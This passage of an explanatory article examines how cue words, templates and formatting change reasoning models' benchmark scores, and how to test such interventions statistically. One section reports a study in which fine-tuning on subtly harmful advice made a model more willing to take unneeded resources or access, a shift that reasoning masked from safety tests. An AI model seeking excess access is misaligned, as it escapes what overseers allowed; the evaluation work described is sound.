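| Qwen3-8B, Mid-Think with "We" | 82.2% | 1,104 |
| Qwen3-8B, Mid-Think with "Okay" | 92.3% | 2,753 |
| Qwen3-8B, think | 94.6% | 5,557 |

The trigger word "We" recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that DASD-4B lost when it did not think, but it did not help Qwen3-8B. This fits the training-data explanation well, since the two models come from the same family. The comparison is less convincing because Yang and colleagues did not report results for "Okay" on DASD-4B, so "Okay" might work on both models.

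Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for the base model Llama-3.1-8B. With their usual prompt, it scored 0.5% on MATH-500 without a cue and 2.0% with "Okay". A prompt with four worked examples raised the score without a cue to 18.7%, but adding "Okay" lowered it to 15.3%. They suggest that Llama's training data may have contained less suitable reasoning text. The model may also be too weak at mathematics for any cue to help much.

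The design of Llama's network is a less likely cause. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning the same base model on R1's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that this version does respond to "Okay", reasoning for longer on GSM8K when its thinking starts with that word instead of "To" or "First". The distilled Qwen and Llama models also favour the same few opening words, as we would expect if both had learned them from R1.

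"Okay" can even lower the score of a model that already writes out solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Qwen's developers trained further on mathematical text, scored 63.3% without a cue and 60.0% with "Okay". When the prompt included worked examples, adding the word lowered its score by 12 points.

### Comparing responses with training documents

If a cue works by association, the model's internal state after the cue should resemble its state when it reads the associated training text. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing hidden states, which are the activations for a single token at one layer, here layer 24 of Olmo-3-7B:

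1. They ran about 12,700 training documents from eight groups of sources through the model and stored 48,496 hidden states.
2. They recorded hidden states at the cue and at every eighth token of the response after it.
3. For each of these, they found the ten most similar stored states, using cosine similarity.
4. They calculated what share of the ten came from each group and compared it with the share for uncued responses.

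| Opening word | Group whose share increased | MATH-500 | Responses with a checking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | Synthetic reasoning traces | 76.9% | 97% |
| "To" | Explanatory mathematics | 56.7% | 5% |
| "Answer" | Short questions and answers | 17.2% | 1% |
| "Problem" | Meta-reasoning | 6.3% | 16% |

The style of each response broadly matched the group. "Okay" led to phrases such as "let me double-check", while "To" led to a direct explanation in numbered or ordered steps.

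The data edit changed the hidden states as well as the accuracy. On the unedited copy, 36% of the nearest states after "Chicken" came from reasoning traces. After the renaming, 79% did, compared with 77% for "Okay". The method also helps explain why "Okay" works only near the start of a response. When the researchers inserted it at the second paragraph, the similarity to reasoning traces was still higher 256 tokens later, but when they inserted it at the fourth, the increase had largely disappeared after 16 tokens.

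The results for "Problem" show that similarity doesn't measure reasoning. Its responses became more similar to documents that Wang and colleagues group as meta-reasoning, yet only 6.3% were correct. This still fits the broader account, in which the model continues an opening with the kind of text it associates with that opening, because such text can list the steps of a solution without carrying them out.

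These comparisons are weaker evidence than the data edits because similarity doesn't show that a particular group of documents caused the behaviour. The groups also overlap. When the researchers guessed a stored state's group from its ten nearest neighbours, they were right 67% of the time.

### What meaning may still contribute

The edits show that the spelling of a cue is arbitrary, but they don't fully separate association from meaning. Replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text gives "chicken" all the contexts in which "okay" appeared. If a word's meaning depends largely on how people use it, the edit transferred the meaning along with the association. The results for "Hmm" and for "Okay" in SmolLM3 also suggest that words with similar everyday uses can share an effect, even when few or no reasoning traces start with them.

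Longer instructions are harder to explain by association alone. The edits cover single words and one three-word phrase, all of which mean roughly "start working through the problem". A request to check the units or list the names in alphabetical order specifies a particular task, and its exact wording may never have appeared in training. Models followed many such requests in the experiments with inserted thoughts, so they must be able to combine familiar words in new ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that richer instructions remain to be tested. One test would be to swap two words, such as "units" and "signs", throughout the training data and see whether the model then checks the wrong one when given new instructions.

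## Testing an intervention before relying on it

An intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another. Before relying on a published one, a user can test it on a few hundred problems with known answers. The test should start with a check of the exact text the model reads, because an error there makes every later measurement misleading.

### How much formatting matters in general

Small changes of format affected language models before reasoning models existed. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks, varying details that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as capitalisation, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". The best and worst formats differed by a median of 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest gap, on Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. A format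 that suited one model often didn't suit another. In two comparisons between models, changing the format turned a lead of at least 2 points into a deficit of at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more robust. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but averaged 69.3%, much closer to the best score than to the worst. The gap between the extremes therefore overstates the effect of a typical format change.

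None of these were reasoning models, but reasoning models are sensitive to format too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models did consistently worse on mathematics without their chat template.

The tag matters less if the developer chooses it before training. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares a model trained with ordinary think tags and one trained with longer markers. The models scored 83.8% and 84.4%, respectively, on MATH-500, but differed by 8 points on LiveCodeBench. This doesn't mean a user can safely swap the tags of a model that has already been trained.

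### Check the exact text and how the model starts

A user should print the rendered prompt as a list of tokens and compare it with the one in the published experiment. A doubled think tag or a missing line break is easy to overlook in ordinary text, and either one makes the prompt different from the one the researchers tested.

Templates can also express the same setting differently. With thinking off, the template in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) inserts only a closing think tag. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a flag in each user message and has no empty block. In its developers' early experiments, explicit flags switched modes more reliably than changes to the template. Copying Qwen3's empty block into either model's prompt would probably create an input that was absent from its training.

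The software that separates reasoning from answers can also have bugs. Laguna's developers found that one parser in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, searched the whole prompt for a closing think tag to decide whether the reasoning had ended. A tag left over from an earlier turn could therefore make it label new reasoning as part of the answer. Another bug silently dropped any text that arrived in the same chunk as a tag. Saving the raw output makes such errors easy to find.

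Next, the user should generate a few dozen normal responses with thinking on and note the first words. If the model usually begins with "We need", a cue such as "Okay" may have little effect. The user should also check for empty responses. *Lucy* (2025) compared three arrangements of tool calls and their results inside or outside Qwen3-4B's thinking block. The arrangements scored 77.4%, 73.8% and 63.0%, and the two with lower scores also produced empty responses.

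### Compare with the right alternatives

The basic comparison is between runs with and without the intervention, using the same model, settings and problems. Both conditions should run on the same machine where possible, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even when they averaged over several runs.

A second comparison should use neutral text of the same length, inserted at the same point. If the neutral text works equally well, the content of the original text isn't responsible for the effect. Kaplan (2026) used this kind of control in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether the model would take more resources or access than it needed. With reasoning off, the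 model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was only about 1 point, so a safety test with reasoning on would have missed the change.

When Kaplan replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, the filler hid roughly half as much of the change as the reasoning did. This estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the effect came from having any text in the thinking phase, rather than from the model reasoning its way to a better answer.

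Neutral text can also lower accuracy, so a comparison with neutral text can't replace a comparison with no intervention. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) added correct but irrelevant remarks to partly finished GSM8K solutions. This lowered accuracy by 0% to 6% across 13 models, with 100 problems per condition.

A test of a change to a prompt's wording should use a control prompt that contains the same information. A request for structured output is often longer and more detailed than an ordinary prompt, and the extra length or detail could itself affect the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) therefore compares such requests with ordinary prose that contains the same information.

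The last comparison uses equal total tokens, to rule out extra computation as the cause. One option is to sample responses from the unmodified model until they total about as many tokens as the intervention uses, then take a majority vote. The count should include the answering phase, where reasoning can continue, and any trial answers that the software discards.

### Sample repeatedly and report an interval

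A difference between two scores means little without an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. For an accuracy p on n problems, with one response to each, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and for the difference between two independent scores it is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Take the scores that Yang and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B on the 500 problems of MATH-500. No-think mode scored 83.2%, Mid-Think with "We" scored 82.2%, and Mid-Think with "Okay" scored 92.3%. The standard errors are

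- no-think mode: √(0.832 × 0.168 / 500) = 0.0167, or 1.67 points
- "We": √(0.822 × 0.178 / 500) = 0.0171, or 1.71 points
- "Okay": √(0.923 × 0.077 / 500) = 0.0119, or 1.19 points

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" and no-think mode | 1.0 point | √(1.71² + 1.67²) ≈ 2.4 points | 0.4 |
| "We" and "Okay" | 10.1 points | √(1.71² + 1.19²) ≈ 2.1 points | 4.8 |

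A difference of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for statistical significance. "Okay" clearly did better than "We", while the difference between "We" and no-think mode could easily be chance. "We" may still have an effect, since the 95% interval is −1.0 ± 1.96 × 2.4, which includes anything from a loss of nearly 6 points to a gain of nearly 4.

The calculation assumes one response per problem, independent problems, and two independent scores. The first assumption probably fails for "Okay", because 92.3% of 500 problems is 461.5, which is not a whole number and suggests an average over several responses per problem. The standard error would then be smaller and the case for "Okay" even stronger.

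The third assumption certainly fails, because every format faced the same problems. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by counting only the problems whose outcome changed. If b problems were correct only with the first format and c only with the second, then

SE(difference) = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If 30 problems were correct only in no-think mode and 25 only with "We", the difference would still be 1 point, but comparing the results problem by problem would reduce its standard error from 2.4 points to 1.5. If each score came from a single run, even this kind of comparison couldn't make a 1-point difference significant. Even if only five problems changed, all in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in 16.

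#### How many responses to sample

Sampling each problem several times reduces the randomness of the responses but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. With K responses per problem, the variance of the score is

(variance between problems + variance between responses / K) / n

In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling four responses per problem instead of one halves the variance, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeated sampling can help paired comparisons more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on MATH-500, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a paired difference as the randomness of the responses. Enough repeated sampling could therefore reduce that standard error by more than half.

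If a test has four responses to each of 500 problems, the user should average the responses to each problem and then calculate the standard error across the 500 averages, because the 2,000 responses are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and groups of related questions.

Small tests need more runs. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily score 24% or 33%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models.

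Repeated runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. In a separate test, results varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. On a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

#### How small an effect the test can find

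Kaplan explains that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. In the unpaired example, where the standard error is 2.4 points, that is a difference of 6.7 points. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many problems, though pairing and repeated sampling are usually easier than adding problems.

Kaplan also recommends running the same condition twice, since the two results should differ only by chance. In Kaplan's check on 40 models and settings, the 95% interval for the self-interest questions wrongly excluded zero in two cases, as many as expected. If the interval excludes zero much more often than expected, something other than the intervention is changing between runs.

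### Vary the task, the answer format and the position

An effect on one benchmark may depend on details of that benchmark. *Entertain, then Cancel* is a good example of how to check for this, because it measures the same effect in several ways. The table shows how thinking changed Qwen3-8B's share of everyday readings of "some".

| What the researchers varied | Change with thinking (points) |
|---|---|
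| Main experiment: full thinking, compared with the off switch | −28.2 |
| Comparison with a forced empty block | −39.7 |
| Larger set of test sentences | −37.7 |
| Three answer options instead of yes or no | −34.0 |
| Thinking limited to 1,024 tokens, then the closing tag alone | −24.4 |
| Thinking limited to 1,024 tokens, then a sentence and the tag | −21.8 |
| Thinking limited to 512 tokens, then a sentence and the tag | +5.1 |
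| Thinking limited to 128 tokens, then a sentence and the tag | +37.2 |

Full thinking made the model more literal in every version, so that finding is fairly secure. But thinking limited to 128 tokens made it less literal, so testing only that setting would have led to the wrong conclusion about full thinking.

The tests should include tasks that are difficult for the model. *Capacity, Not Format* reports that structured output lowered Claude Opus 4.7's AIME score by 5.3 points, and suggests that strong models seem unaffected by such requests mainly because the usual tests are too easy for them. The answer format also matters, because a model that writes out its calculations on open-ended questions may answer yes/no questions without writing any. Users should also test a cue at the position where they plan to insert it, because "Okay", for example, can help at the start of a response but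 do harm a few paragraphs later.

If the model will be making decisions rather than solving problems with correct answers, the test also needs to vary the wording of the question. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas in four wordings, such as whether someone should or should not take an action, and collected 30 responses to each. After they adjusted for the direction of the question, support for the action differed by an average of 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable wordings. Reasoning reduced the inconsistency in some models but not all. Two of the wordings used "if" or "even if", which may change the meaning slightly, so some of the difference may not be an error.

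### Repeat the test after every model update

A provider can change a model without changing its name. In an experiment that Kaplan describes, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testers who keep a fixed set of test prompts and the raw responses can compare each new version with the old one problem by problem.

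Further training can also change what a format does. Reinforcement learning in no-think mode can bring reasoning back, and ordinary fine-tuning can remove it from think mode. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers contained explanations but no thinking. They measured how often each model wrote a valid thinking block, defined as complete, not empty and separable from the answer.

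Qwen3-8B and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid thinking blocks on chemistry questions, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the training had worked.

The loss also spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid thinking block in only 60% of its responses after training with empty blocks. Of those responses, 98% were correct, compared with about 53% of the rest, as implied by the overall accuracy of 80%. The model could apparently still reason well but did so less often, though the problems on which it kept reasoning may also have been easier.

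The training examples had no thinking, so the researchers either included an empty thinking block or left out the thinking tags. The better choice depended on the model. On chemistry questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept valid thinking in 71% of responses after training with empty blocks and in none after training without tags. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B did better without tags, although empty blocks are its default for such data.

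One remedy is to exclude the empty block from the training error, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for leaving it empty. This kept the rate of valid thinking high on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and the Nemotron model. Olmo-3-7B was harder to fix. Even when Twist and colleagues added reasoning written by GPT-5-mini to the training data, the model's rate of valid thinking on GSM8K fell to 22%, mostly because it left its thinking unfinished. These tests used 256 questions per subject, so small differences between the remedies are uncertain.

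### Signs of failure

| Sign | Probable meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains two opening think tags | The template already adds the tag | The rendered prompt, token by token |
| Reasoning appears in the answer field, or text is missing | The parser has split the response incorrectly | The raw output |
| The cue has no visible effect | The model's reasoning normally begins differently, or the test is too small | The first words of normal responses, and the interval for the difference |
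| The thinking is short but the answer is long | The reasoning has moved into the answering phase | Total tokens, a second end-of-thinking tag, and words like "wait" |
| Responses are empty or stop partway | The model reached the token limit, or the arrangement of tags is unfamiliar to it | Why generation stopped, and whether a higher limit helps |
| Accuracy falls and more answers are unreadable | The intervention has disrupted the answer format | Accuracy among readable answers, and a sample of the failures |
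| A neutral sentence works equally well | The effect comes from the added text or length, not its content | A differently worded neutral sentence, and a comparison at equal total tokens |
| The gain disappears in a second set of runs | The first result was probably chance | More responses per problem, and a paired interval |
| The effect reverses at another token limit | The result depends on where the thinking stops | Several limits, including full thinking |
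| Scores hold after fine-tuning but thinking blocks are empty or missing | The model has lost its reasoning format | The share of valid thinking blocks, and how the training data represented missing thinking |
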